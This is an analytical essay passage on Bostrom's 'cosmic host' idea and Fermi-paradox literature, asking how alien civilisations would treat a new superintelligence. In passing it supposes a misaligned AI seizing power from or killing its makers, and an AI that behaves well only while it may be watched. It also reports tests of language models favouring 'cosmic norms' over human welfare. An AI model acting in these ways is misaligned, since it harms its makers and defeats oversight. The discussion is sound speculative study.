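Suppose the AI controls 10^11 galaxies, and trade would raise C from zero to 1%. That would increase the total by 0.1%, so the AI should be willing to give up about 10^8 galaxies in return. Bostrom puts the figure at 10^9, which is ten times too high by his own formula.

He then supposes that the alien AIs capture only 1% of the gains from the trade, that only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have only 1% of the influence within that group. With the corrected figure, people would still receive about 100 galaxies, rather than Bostrom's 1,000. He chose all these numbers for illustration, and the calculation leaves out the chance that such trade doesn't work at all.

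Bostrom also describes ways the arrangement could go wrong. If many AIs want the same cookies, distant AIs will make them anyway, and the new AI gets them without giving anything in return. If every AI that makes a cookie gains influence, a distant AI might waste resources copying itself. Counting only AIs that arose independently would remove that incentive, but an older AI could then increase its share by preventing new ones from arising. Bostrom thinks distance would usually make this impossible. A neighbour with probes near Earth could do it, so a plan for attracting help from distant AIs might give a nearby one a reason to attack.

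Even a kind AI might want vast resources. Bostrom points out that on some utilitarian views, one more happy mind adds as much value to a world of ten billion as to a world of ten. An AI with those values would always have a use for another star's resources, because they could support more happy minds.

### When the host would want people to solve alignment

If people align an AI with human values, and those values are easily satisfied, the AI should be fairly easy to live with. A misaligned AI may be more likely to seek unlimited resources, so the host might prefer that people solve alignment.

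Bostrom describes one case in which the cosmic host would not want humans to succeed at alignment. If alignment failures give AIs everywhere the same goal, and most of the host's members arose from such failures, they may well prefer another AI that shares their goal, however many resources it wants, to one that serves humans. If failures can produce several competing goals, the host may again prefer that humans succeed, because a failure could create a rival.

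The exception is narrower than it appears, because AIs whose goals are worded the same way can still be competitors. If each AI wants high reward for itself, a newcomer that also wants high reward for itself doesn't help the others. They would prefer a newcomer that wanted them to get high reward. So the host would favour failure only if the shared goal were about the state of the world, such as the number of paperclips in it, and did not depend on which AI achieved it.

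Bostrom considers the more relaxed view that any AI we build is fair to the host. If civilisations like ours built all the host's members, and those members already hold every goal we might choose, our AI would be one more sample from the same distribution. He thinks this argument is very shaky, because civilisations like ours may not have built the other members, and the norms may give more weight to powerful members than to typical ones.

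An AI that pleases the host could still be bad for people. Bostrom suggests that it may be technically easier to give a superintelligence easily satisfied goals than to align it fully with what humans want. In 2022 he hoped that a good cosmic citizen would also look after its makers, adding that "a little might go a long way". But unless cosmic norms protect an AI's makers, the host could welcome an AI that had neglected or even killed them.

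### What the host would think of delay

Delaying superintelligence could affect whether anyone ever builds one and what it is like, as well as when it arrives. Bostrom thinks the lost time itself probably matters little, because a century is negligible on an astronomical timescale. A benevolent host might still care about the roughly 60 million people who die each year. The population of digital minds may also be doubling about once a year, so a one-year pause just before superintelligence could more than double the total time that such minds spend running before it arrives.

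A delay that became permanent would matter much more. Bostrom thinks most delays make it more likely that nobody ever builds a superintelligence, because humanity could go extinct or stagnate permanently in the meantime, for instance under a regime that uses AI to suppress dissent. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops voluntarily to check its safety measures, and the length of the pause is limited because competitors eventually catch up. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to impose a global moratorium. Opposition to AI may harden during those months, and the agencies that enforce the ban may gain influence and a reason to extend it.

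A rough calculation shows why a patient host would care so much about permanent outcomes. If a region stays useful for a billion years, a century's delay loses one ten-millionth of that time. If the delay also raises the chance of permanent failure by more than one in ten million, the host should worry more about that added risk than about the lost time. By the same reasoning, it should want people to wait a century if waiting raises the chance of a cooperative AI by more than one in ten million.

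The host's view of delay therefore depends heavily on how timing affects the AI's character, and Bostrom finds even the direction of that effect unclear. More time could help people solve alignment and see the reasons for respecting cosmic norms. An earlier start might leave less spare computing power for the AI to exploit, which could make its growth less explosive and easier to manage. The host also might or might not find an aligned AI more agreeable. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, the host dislikes delays that greatly raise the risk of permanent failure. Other things may well not be equal, so the argument gives little reason to oppose a pause that is likely to end.

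Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) also warns of a pause that "calcifies into a de facto permaban". In many of the cases it models, it favours moving quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls this position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's paper adds no support for the argument about the host. It considers the interests of people alive today and sets aliens aside as one of several "arcane" matters.

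### Which assumptions hold up

The case for a cosmic welcome rests on a ladder of five assumptions, each of which depends on those before it:

1. Rationality: advanced civilisations and AIs reason in ways that we can usefully model as rational.
2. Coordination: at least some of them can coordinate on a large scale, perhaps without contact.
3. Preferences: they have stable preferences about what happens across the cosmos.
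4. Normativity: some of those preferences give outsiders a moral or self-interested reason to comply.
5. Discoverability: a superintelligence can find out what those preferences are.

If, for illustration, each of the five assumptions had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about one in three.

Some degree of rationality seems safe to assume, because a civilisation that sends probes between stars must be good at choosing ways to achieve its goals. That much rationality is enough for trade and deterrence. But aliens need not share human ideas about morality or decision theory, since octopuses solve the problems they face very well without either.

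Civilisations near enough to deal with one another could plausibly coordinate, but it is doubtful that civilisations could do so if they can only guess how the others think. If distant civilisations don't coordinate, there may be many local sets of norms instead of one shared across the cosmos. Some civilisations will probably have lasting preferences about distant regions, but others may care only about their own. If only a small minority care about distant regions, their wishes have a weaker moral claim on a newcomer, although a powerful minority could still enforce them.

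If the host can reward or punish, there are self-interested reasons to comply with its rules, even if those rules are pure domination. Moral reasons to comply need more support. Bostrom suggests that the host may know more about right and wrong than we do, since it surpasses us in almost every other kind of knowledge. But the host could know what is right and do something else, so its rules would be a poor guide to its moral knowledge.

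Discoverability is the weakest of the five, and Bostrom's case for building superintelligence depends on it. A superintelligence would reason far better than people, but reasoning alone may not reveal whether a host exists or what it wants. No evidence can arrive from a host beyond the observable universe, and two superintelligences might make different guesses about such a host.

Better knowledge could also weaken an AI's motive to follow norms. Bostrom concedes that some self-interested reasons for following them may depend on particular kinds of uncertainty. An AI that doesn't know whether anyone is watching has a reason to behave well. If it learns that nobody is watching, it needs a moral motive to keep behaving well, and intelligence alone may not give it one.

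A more modest argument about neighbours needs few of these assumptions. Whether or not cosmic norms exist, a strong civilisation has reason to prefer a cooperative neighbour with easily satisfied goals to a quarrelsome one. It is less clear why the civilisation would prefer such a neighbour to an empty star system. If it can reach the region, it could send an AI of its own design, which it would have more reason to trust than one built by strangers. If it can't reach the region, it gains from the newcomer only if coordination without contact works. To be welcome nearby, the newcomer would have to offer something the civilisation could not easily make for itself, such as new ideas. Otherwise the civilisation would need some reason to respect the newcomer's claim to its own star system.

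## The case for leaving it alone

A civilisation that neither fears a new superintelligence nor wants anything from it can leave it alone. It might not care about the newcomer, or it might respect it, want to study it, or want young civilisations to stay different from one another. People on Earth could not tell these motives apart while the AI stayed at home, but each would lead the civilisation to respond differently once the AI grew.

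### Indifference

An old machine civilisation may need nothing from a young one, because it can probably make anything the newcomer could offer. One more star system would also add little to what it already holds. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* suggests that extra resources bring smaller and smaller benefits, so advanced societies may have no incentive to colonise entire galaxies. De Visscher expects such a civilisation to be silent without trying to hide, because any signal that strangers could pick up is wasted energy, which an efficient machine would avoid.

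This attitude might not survive the newcomer's expansion. Suppose the old civilisation lives 1,000 light-years from Earth and wants only the stars it already has. It would see the AI's probes leave 1,000 years after launch. If they travel at a tenth of the speed of light, they would arrive 9,000 years after that, but at 90% of the speed of light they would arrive only 111 years after it saw them leave. The old civilisation can ignore slow probes for a very long time, but it would need to prepare defences against fast ones in advance, which would mean it was no longer entirely indifferent.

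A civilisation might also seem indifferent because it is dormant. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, proposed that aliens may be aestivating, which means sleeping through a warm season. They start from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In roughly 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to about 3 × 10^−30 degrees, and the same energy will then erase about 10^30 times as many bits. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would therefore gather raw materials and wait. It could ignore people in the meantime, but it would have good reason to stop a superintelligence that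 began using up the materials it was saving.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that such a civilisation would gain nothing by waiting. Erasing a bit moves disorder out of the computer, and Sandberg and colleagues assumed that it must go into the background radiation. But the universe is full of objects at different temperatures that can absorb it just as well today. On this analysis, waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up. Until then it has a reason to take more, including matter that is cold and inert.

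In both accounts, a civilisation that wants as much computation as possible cares who controls the stars. Only a civilisation with easily satisfied goals could stay indifferent, and only while the new superintelligence didn't interfere with it. Such civilisations may be the least likely to have machines near Earth, because they have little reason to spread. A nearby observer is more likely to want resources or to have come out of curiosity.

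### The zoo hypothesis

In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the best-known account of an observer that watches without interfering, the astronomer John Ball suggested that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and that others "have set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo". His hypothesis is very hard to disprove because Ball predicted that people will never find these observers, who don't want to be found and have the technology to make sure of it (quoted in Nielsen, *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, 2015).

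*Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) summarises several versions that Ball considered. The observers might forbid all entry, allow a few scientists to study Earth discreetly, or meddle now and then. They might also be running the planet as a laboratory experiment, in which case they could have arranged the arrival of a superintelligence.

How advanced civilisations would respond to a new superintelligence depends on why they had stayed away from us. Duncan Forgan's *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) mentions three possible reasons: humans are too primitive, interfering with a civilisation at our stage is dangerous, or we are an interesting example for alien historians.

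If advanced civilisations stay away because people are primitive, a superintelligence might end that policy. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) describes the idea that a "Galactic Club" of civilisations will make contact only when we reach some technological, intellectual or social milestone. It proposes setting up a website inviting any civilisation already watching to get in touch, for instance by email. Building a superintelligence is an obvious technological milestone, but an AI that had seized power from its makers might not meet a social one.

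Curious observers would avoid interfering, at least at first. An intelligence explosion may happen only once in a civilisation's history, and interfering just beforehand would ruin the observation. Staying hidden would be much harder afterwards, because a superintelligence could search the solar system thoroughly.

Sandberg and colleagues point out that a mature civilisation with younger ones inside its territory must eventually either limit their technology or bring them into its own system. It could leave humans alone for thousands of years without making that choice, but a superintelligence might force it to choose within decades between containing the AI by limiting it and welcoming the AI into its system.

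Respect for Earth's development could also mean respect for the planet's history or for its people, and the two can conflict. Suppose a misaligned AI is about to kill the people who built it. An observer that values the planet's undisturbed history might let this happen, as a wildlife film crew lets a lion kill a zebra, but one that respects people's right to choose their own future has a reason to intervene, since they didn't choose to die.

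### Smart's argument from diversity

In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilisations turn inward, a reason for silence that has little to do with protecting newcomers. They build ever smaller, denser and more efficient computers and end up in something like a black hole, where he thinks civilisations could eventually meet and merge. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), Smart expects each to arrive with unique but incomplete science and experience, so that they can all learn by comparing what they know.

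Earlier contact would leave civilisations with less to compare. They are so far apart, and in Smart's account turn inward so quickly, that they have little chance of a two-way conversation first. They can only send one-way messages or probes, which will make the recipients develop more like the sender. Smart suggests that advanced civilisations might therefore come to regard sending them as unethical, in which case people on Earth would hear nothing, as the zoo hypothesis predicts.

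Suppose ten civilisations each discover a random fifth of everything worth knowing. Together they know 89% of it. If a message from one leads the other nine to discover the same fifth, all ten know only 20% between them. But the recipients might use the message to avoid repeating the sender's work. If each then discovers the same amount as before, chosen at random from what the sender had missed, the ten know 94% between them. Smart's argument therefore works only if recipients mostly imitate the sender.

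A civilisation that wanted to preserve variety would avoid contacting a new superintelligence, but might try hard to stop it from contacting others, because one AI that sent its software to every star within reach could make much of the galaxy the same. The AI might also destroy variety on its own planet by killing its makers, which would be another reason to intervene.

Smart largely avoids this problem because he expects the AI to turn inward too. He regards civilisations that remain in ordinary space as very rare failures of development, by analogy with organisms, which rarely fail late in development. But organisms develop reliably because natural selection removed the lineages that didn't. We know of no similar process that shaped civilisations, so Smart has to suppose that universes themselves reproduce and evolve. If he is wrong and even a few superintelligences expand, a civilisation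 that wants variety will have to police them.

### The single defector

A ban on contact would fail if anyone sent a single message or spacecraft, as Forgan (2016) notes in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*. Small chances of defection add up across many civilisations, just as small risks of catastrophe do. If 100 civilisations decide independently and each is 99% likely to comply, the chance that nobody defects is 37%. With 1,000 civilisations, it is about 0.004%. Each civilisation may also contain billions of individuals, any of whom might have access to a transmitter.

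In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, Crawford (2026) considers the zoo hypothesis the most plausible way to reconcile a galaxy full of civilisations with the lack of evidence for them, but he doubts it because he sees no reason why they would all follow the same rules. On the most optimistic inputs to the Drake equation, one new civilisation appears every year, or about 10 billion over the galaxy's history. Even if only one in a billion ever broke the rules, about ten would have done so. Crawford thinks it more likely that civilisations have always been rare.

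The objection is weaker against a local rule. Only the observers who can reach a young superintelligence need to leave it alone, and there may be few or none. Forgan allows that Earth could lie in a region held by one conservative group determined to avoid contact.

A superintelligence would make it more tempting to break a rule against contact. A civilisation that broke the rule to talk to Bronze Age farmers would gain very little, whereas a superintelligence could become a powerful ally or a dangerous rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 independent observers are within reach and each has a 0.01% chance of breaking the rule in a given century. The chance that at least one does is about 1%, so the rule should last around 10,000 years on average. If the new AI raises each observer's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one breaks the rule that century rises to 87%.

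### A power that enforces the rule

Defenders of the zoo hypothesis can reply that a dominant civilisation would make the others comply. In 2011 T. W. Hair suggested that the first civilisation in the galaxy could do this. If the arrival times of civilisations follow a bell curve, the first may appear long before the second and could then influence all the later ones while they are young.

Forgan tested the idea with a simulation. He placed civilisations at random in a ring of the Milky Way between about 20,000 and 33,000 light-years from the centre, and gave each a random starting date and lifetime. A newcomer joined an older civilisation's group if a signal from the older one could arrive before the newcomer emerged and both survived long enough to communicate. Otherwise it started a new group with its own customs.

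Most settings produced several groups, which Forgan calls "Galactic Cliques", rather than a single club. With 500 civilisations, a single club required an average lifetime of more than about 250,000 years, and it formed more easily when civilisations arose close together in time. When lifetimes averaged 100,000 years and starting dates were widely spread, every civilisation was in a group by itself unless there were more than 300.

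Forgan also concludes that one ancient, long-lived civilisation would not unite the galaxy, but that is probably because of the lifetimes he tried. Light crosses his ring in about 65,000 years, so a first civilisation that survived for 100 million years could send its rules across the ring before nearly all the later ones emerged.

It could also do more than send signals, a possibility the simulation leaves out. Sandberg and colleagues argue that one civilisation could use the resources of a single solar system to send probes to almost every star in a large part of the visible universe. A head start of a billion years would be more than enough time to dominate the local supercluster. If the founders died out, their machines could keep enforcing the rule. De Visscher's merged AIs would need no enforcement only if their distant parts never disagreed.

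Forgan thinks that if a single rule holds across the galaxy, some group has probably imposed it by political or military means, perhaps against others' wishes. The safety of a new superintelligence would then depend on that group's motives, and the group might be one of the quiet rulers that let a civilisation develop and don't intervene until late.

Enforcement has practical problems too. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (2024) includes the objection that a preserve needs clear markings so that outsiders know to keep out. Firing on approaching ships is a clumsy warning and might start a war with a civilisation that controls many stars. The markings must also be visible to those ships but not from Earth. The enforcer could aim narrow beams outwards, but a superintelligence that sent probes past the boundary could look back and detect them.

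By then the superintelligence could itself defect. An enforcer that wanted to protect younger worlds would have to stop the AI from contacting them, and so could no longer leave it alone.

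## Whether long survival favours cooperation

How an old civilisation treats a new superintelligence depends partly on what kinds of civilisation last long enough to meet one. Some writers expect old civilisations to be peaceful because violent ones do not last. Others expect the survivors to be those that spread fastest, and still others expect them to vary.

Hostile civilisations can be rare, even if many new ones are hostile, when peaceful ones last much longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of new civilisations are hostile, but hostile ones last 10,000 years and peaceful ones last 10 million. At any moment, only about one civilisation in 2,300 will be hostile. But if hostile civilisations last as long as peaceful ones, perhaps because they destroy rivals early, their share stays at 30%.

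Territory matters as well as the number of civilisations of each kind, because a newcomer is more likely to appear near a civilisation that holds many stars. If each short-lived hostile civilisation held 1,000 star systems and each peaceful one held one, the hostile ones would hold 30% of all occupied systems despite being so rare.

### Collective defence

Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, argues that attackers are rare because cooperative civilisations defend one another. A civilisation that can settle other stars can also fight a war against its own colonies, and it loses control of them almost at once. The colonists gradually become better adapted to space than the people at home, so the home planet cannot be sure of winning. The civilisation therefore has to learn to live with equals before it expands. Borisenko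 adds that even if cooperation began as a random trait, like a gene, civilisations that had it would outcompete those that did not. They would not need standing weapons, since they could build them after identifying an attacker.

Borisenko presents no model of this competition and relies on Korhonen for the claim that a network can defend itself. Korhonen's argument about deterrence gives an attacker reason to fear punishment. Borisenko also needs bystanders to punish attacks on others, although each would prefer somebody else to do it. In the standard version of this volunteer's dilemma, the chance that none of n neighbours acts is

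k^(n/(n − 1))

where k is the burden of acting, as a share of what each neighbour gains if somebody acts. If k is a half, the chance that nobody acts is 25% with two neighbours and 46% with ten. If k is a tenth, it is 1% with two and 8% with ten. A network is therefore reliable when punishing an attacker is easy, and adding members does not make it more so.

The claim about the cooperative gene has a similar gap. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes a game called the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, but a stag hunter whose partner deserts gets nothing. Suppose an alliance is worth 4 to a civilisation if its partner keeps the agreement and 0 if not, while staying independent is worth 3. Joining is worthwhile only if the partner is more than 75% likely to keep the agreement. Cooperation can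 therefore last once it is common, but a rare cooperator does badly and its trait dies out.

Clustering could solve this problem. A cooperative civilisation surrounded by its own colonies would deal mostly with other cooperators, so cooperation could survive while it was still rare in the galaxy. But the resulting alliances would be made up of relatives, and would not include a superintelligence from an unrelated planet. Members could be loyal to each other and hostile to outsiders, as in Choi and Bowles's model of human groups.

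Borisenko also concludes that a benevolent civilisation almost certainly exists within 100 light-years. This assumes that expansion stops when civilisations occupy somewhere between 1% and 99% of habitable planets, but no calculation supports the 1% figure. Borisenko counts about 1,000 candidate stars within 100 light-years, so if each had one habitable planet, even 1% would give about ten civilisations.

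If Borisenko is right, a new superintelligence would get a mixed reception. The network would want to contact young civilisations in time to help them avoid disaster, but it would also destroy self-replicating probes. Borisenko describes two kinds of dangerous outsider, both young. One believes the dark forest argument and attacks a civilisation it has detected. The other decides that it is alone and expands carelessly, as a new superintelligence might well do.

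### Diminishing returns

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* bases its case for cooperation on the diminishing returns of wealth. In its example, two of four foragers are willing to share. A forager with a large haul gains little by keeping all of it, while a portion could save a companion who found nothing. When their luck changes, the companion shares in return. The two sharers survive, while the other two eventually die.

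The paper uses a strict definition of diminishing returns: a benefit has them if it eventually grows more slowly than every root of the resources used (the square root, the cube root and so on). A logarithm meets this condition. The paper proves that a benefit that meets the condition still does so when repeated any feasible number of times. For example, the cube of a logarithm also eventually grows more slowly than any root.

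This proof cannot show that a superintelligence would get diminishing returns from resources. The evidence for diminishing returns comes from people, whose satisfaction with life rises roughly with the logarithm of their income. But an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would benefit twice as much from twice the material.

Even with logarithmic returns, a civilisation has a reason to expand, because every doubling adds the same benefit. Going from one star to two is worth as much as going from 50 billion to 100 billion. According to the paper, colonisation can't stay exponential because colonies take up space, so later doublings would take longer. But self-replicating probes would need almost no further effort from the civilisation that launched them.

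Restraint makes more sense if a civilisation wants colonies only as insurance. If each colony has an independent 50% chance of surviving, ten give a 99.9% chance that at least one survives, and an eleventh adds almost nothing.

It is also doubtful that the lesson from foragers applies between stars. Foragers live close together and can share food within hours. Borisenko argues that civilisations have little to fight over because moving material between stars would not be worthwhile, but the distances involved also make it hard to send material help. The evolutionary argument applies only to AIs that meet the conditions for evolution, such as having rivals that do better or worse. A superintelligence that took over its planet within a few years might never have needed to cooperate with an equal.

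The paper predicts that people will cooperate more as they become richer and safer, other things being equal. It cites long declines in homicide and prejudice while world income per person rose by about 1,400%. Many other things changed too, and the paper notes one study that could not establish that deaths in war per person have fallen. War resembles what one civilisation might do to another more closely than homicide does.

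The paper cites some experiments in which people gave away a smaller share of larger sums and lied more readily for larger rewards. It treats such findings as support for its argument, because any given sum matters less to the wealthy. But a new superintelligence could threaten everything a rich civilisation has. Wealth might make that civilisation more generous in small matters without making it more willing to risk its survival.

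### Why a few exceptions could matter

Simon Knutsson suggests that to colonise space, a species will probably have to cooperate instead of fighting endlessly. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, on this suggestion. Tomasik replies that authoritarian rule or strong group loyalty could also stop the infighting, but neither would make the species kind to outsiders.

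Intelligence does not guarantee cooperation either, if it is compatible with almost any goal. Whatever most civilisations want, the ones that spread will hold the most territory. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), which sets out Hanson's "grabby" civilisations model, argues that species, cultures and organisations on Earth have repeatedly moved into empty territory when they could. Selection favoured behaviour that helped them expand, whatever the individuals' motives. The paper accepts that any one civilisation may have only a tiny chance of expanding quickly and indefinitely.

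*Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) applies similar reasoning to a civilisation that already fills a galaxy. If self-replicating spacecraft are easy to build, a mild wish to go further at any one of its 10^11 star systems is enough to send a mission beyond the galaxy. For illustration, if each system had a one in ten billion chance of sending such a mission, about ten would send one. But because the paper considers only civilisations that have already spread across a galaxy, it gives no reason to think that civilisations that have stayed at home will leave.

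*Against the Empire* (2008) objects to treating expansion as the default. It argues that life's tendency to fill every niche tells us little about colonising space, which will always be demanding under known physics. Active opposition would make colonisation much harder, which supports Borisenko's argument if cooperative neighbours do resist. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* replies that it would be surprising if every civilisation refused to expand. A minority might want backups or scientific outposts, and over millions of years one old civilisation could seed a large region.

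That minority could spread without being hostile, using a small share of local resources and avoiding planets with life. Selection for spreading favours attacking a neighbour only where the neighbour has something the expansionist civilisation wants or might obstruct its expansion.

Age could also make a civilisation more fearful. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a civilisation living aboard vessels that move so close to the speed of light that time passes thousands of times more slowly for it than for the galaxy. A vessel heading for Earth at such a speed could see 10,000 years of human history in less than a year, and a five-year intelligence explosion in about two hours. The paper argues that such a civilisation would have strong reasons to hide or to send probes that destroy possible enemies in advance.

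### Whether different goals lead to the same conduct

Predictions of hostility often assume instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as survival, better technology and more resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow (2024) tests this claim by imagining a superintelligence called Sia with random desires. He assigns a score to each way the world could turn out, based on how much Sia likes it. The scores are independent, have the same average and are as likely to be above it as below. Sia chooses the option with the highest expected score.

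Between any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With more options, Gallow finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. A gamble mixes good and bad outcomes, so its expected score tends to be close to the average, whereas a certain outcome is more likely to be the best or the worst. Over a series of decisions, Sia also leans towards keeping her present desires and having more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources.

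The bias towards choices that leave more options later may bring back some of what Gallow rejects. Suppose that 99 possible plans begin with gathering resources and only one begins with staying put. Any two plans are equally likely to be the better one, but there is a 99% chance that the best of all 100 begins with gathering resources. In an online reply to criticism, Gallow explained that he wanted to prove results about every model, not a particular one. The disagreement is therefore about how often gathering resources opens up more plans than it rules out. For example, if Sia only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay her.

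The philosopher Sharadin (2025) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that, if promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved, we should always compare an action with an alternative. Gathering extreme amounts of resources makes almost any goal more likely to be achieved than gathering none, but often no more likely than gathering moderate amounts. For example, a person who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. The fear of superintelligence depends on the claim that extreme amounts promote a goal better than moderate amounts, which Sharadin thinks is false for many goals.

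Gum is an easy case, but an AI that wanted to protect something for a billion years against unknown enemies could almost always improve its chances a little with more resources. Sharadin shows that many goals do not require extreme resources, but not that superintelligences will usually have such goals.

These arguments weaken friendly predictions too. Sharadin notes that philosophers have long hoped that different goals would lead to good conduct. On a common reading, Kant argued that people have reason to want a world in which they help one another, because their powers are limited and they will sometimes need help. A civilisation that never needs help lacks this reason. Almost any goal would be better served by cooperating with equals than by fighting them forever, but the same isn't true of helping a weak newcomer rather than ignoring it. If Sia's desires are random, she is as likely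 to prefer destroying a newcomer as she is to prefer helping it. Shared norms would have to come from something more than rationality, such as the contact, influence or mutual prediction that Bostrom describes.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute one of the biases that Gallow accepts. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, outsiders would have less reason to rely on a machine civilisation's promises over centuries or to believe its threats.

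None of this refutes the argument that selection favours expansion. If goals vary at random and only a few civilisations want to expand, those few could still end up with most of the territory.

### What language models choose

People can already question machine minds. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a forum post from March 2026, tested whether written principles could persuade language models to side with a cosmic host. It used 30 scenarios that language models had written using ideas from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each, a model had to choose whether to prioritise human welfare, the reduction of suffering or cosmic norms. It chose without special instructions, and again after reading principles based on a 10% or 90% chance that a cosmic host exists. Most tests had three runs.

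Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose cosmic norms 18% of the time without instructions and 35% with the 90% version of the instructions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 7% to 10%, a difference of about one scenario in 30, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose cosmic norms less often. Claude models generally favoured human welfare, while GPT models favoured reducing suffering. Almost every model except Gemini most often ranked cosmic norms last.

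Gemini 3 Pro moved even further, by 25 points, when given abstract principles for choosing policies, with no mention of aliens or simulations. This suggests it was responding to more than the science fiction. But the principles also left out a rule that put preventing severe suffering first, which could explain part of the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro, leaned more towards human welfare.

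The models also leaned towards a human-centred view in long conversations. Claude Opus 4.1, instructed to be slightly more sympathetic to the cosmic host, had largely stopped defending it by about the twenty-fourth turn. Even Gemini justified its most cosmic proposals on the grounds that they would help human civilisation survive. Bostrom warns that insisting on our own norms at all costs may be unwise, but the models mostly sided with humanity or with those who suffer.

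These results are very weak evidence about alien minds, because all the models learned from human writing and their makers then trained them to be helpful and harmless to people. According to the post, the models may also have been repeating familiar patterns, and newer models have since replaced them. The project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, lists further tests in which models play stag hunts. These tests could show how a model acts when its reward depends on another player, but not how an alien would act.

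The clearest lesson may be how much the models differed. With the 90% principles, Claude Opus 4.5 moved mainly towards reducing suffering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly towards cosmic norms, and Opus 4.6 barely changed. Three models from one company responded so differently to the same text that it is risky to assume unrelated superintelligences would agree.

### The typical neighbour and the worst one

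Suppose cooperation usually wins, and only 1% of civilisations would attack a new superintelligence. If one civilisation can reach it, the chance of an attack is 1%. If 100 independent civilisations can, the chance that at least one attacks is 63%. A ban on contact among that many would probably fail for the same reason. As more civilisations come within reach of the newcomer, its fate depends more on the most hostile of them and less on how civilisations typically behave.

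The peaceful majority can change this only by stopping attacks, because disapproval alone would offer no protection. If the other 99 civilisations blocked 90% of attacks, the chance that one got through would fall to just under 10%.

One generous civilisation among 100 might help the newcomer, but it could not restore an AI and its makers after another civilisation had destroyed them. Its protection would have to stop every attack until the newcomer could defend itself or had copies in places that no attacker could find.

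Older civilisations face the same problem when they judge newcomers. Even if nearly all new superintelligences are harmless, a peaceful civilisation might restrict every one of them because it cannot tell which would start a galaxy-wide catastrophe.

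## Whether anyone could detect and stop it in time

A civilisation that wants to destroy or contain a new superintelligence has to learn that it exists and then reach it before it spreads too far to stop. Light delay makes both hard for an attacker at another star, but they are easy for a probe already in the solar system.

### How long a newcomer has

An observer D light-years away learns of the event after D years. If it immediately sends a weapon at v times the speed of light, the weapon takes another D/v years. The time between the AI's creation and the strike is therefore

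T = D + D/v

At 100 light-years and half the speed of light, the newcomer has 100 + 200 = 300 years.

| Observer's distance | News arrives | Laser beam hits | Weapon at half light speed hits | Weapon at a tenth of light speed hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years (nearest star) | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 12.6 years | 46 years |
| 20 light-years | 20 years | 40 years | 60 years | 220 years |
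| 100 light-years | 100 years | 200 years | 300 years | 1,100 years |
| 1,000 light-years | 1,000 years | 2,000 years | 3,000 years | 11,000 years |

The newcomer can use this time to leave. Suppose it launches probes 20 years after its creation, and they also travel at half the speed of light. They reach the observer's star, 100 light-years away, in year 220, 80 years before the observer's weapon reaches Earth. If the observer is D light-years away and both sides have equally fast spacecraft, the newcomer's probes arrive first if it launches them within D years of its creation. Even at a tenth of the speed of light, its probes could be 28 light-years from Earth by year 300. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* counts about 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years, so a sphere with a radius of 28 light-years would hold roughly 220.

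An attacker could launch sooner by reacting to an earlier sign of technology. Suppose the superintelligence appears in 2030 and the sign is strong radio broadcasting, which began around 1930. A weapon travelling at half the speed of light could arrive by 2030 only if the attacker lived within 33 light-years, a region with about 370 star systems. Farming may have changed the carbon dioxide and methane in Earth's air 6,000 to 7,000 years ago, although *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) notes that scientists still debate this. An attacker that reacted to farming could live 2,000 light-years away, but it would have to launch its weapon about 4,000 years before the superintelligence existed, when it knew only that Earth had farming.

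A probe in the asteroid belt faces almost none of this delay. News reaches it in under an hour, and a weapon moving at 50 kilometres per second would cover 300 million kilometres in about ten weeks. The probe can also keep observing until the last moment and use no more force than necessary, whereas a distant attacker has to commit to an attack based on old information.

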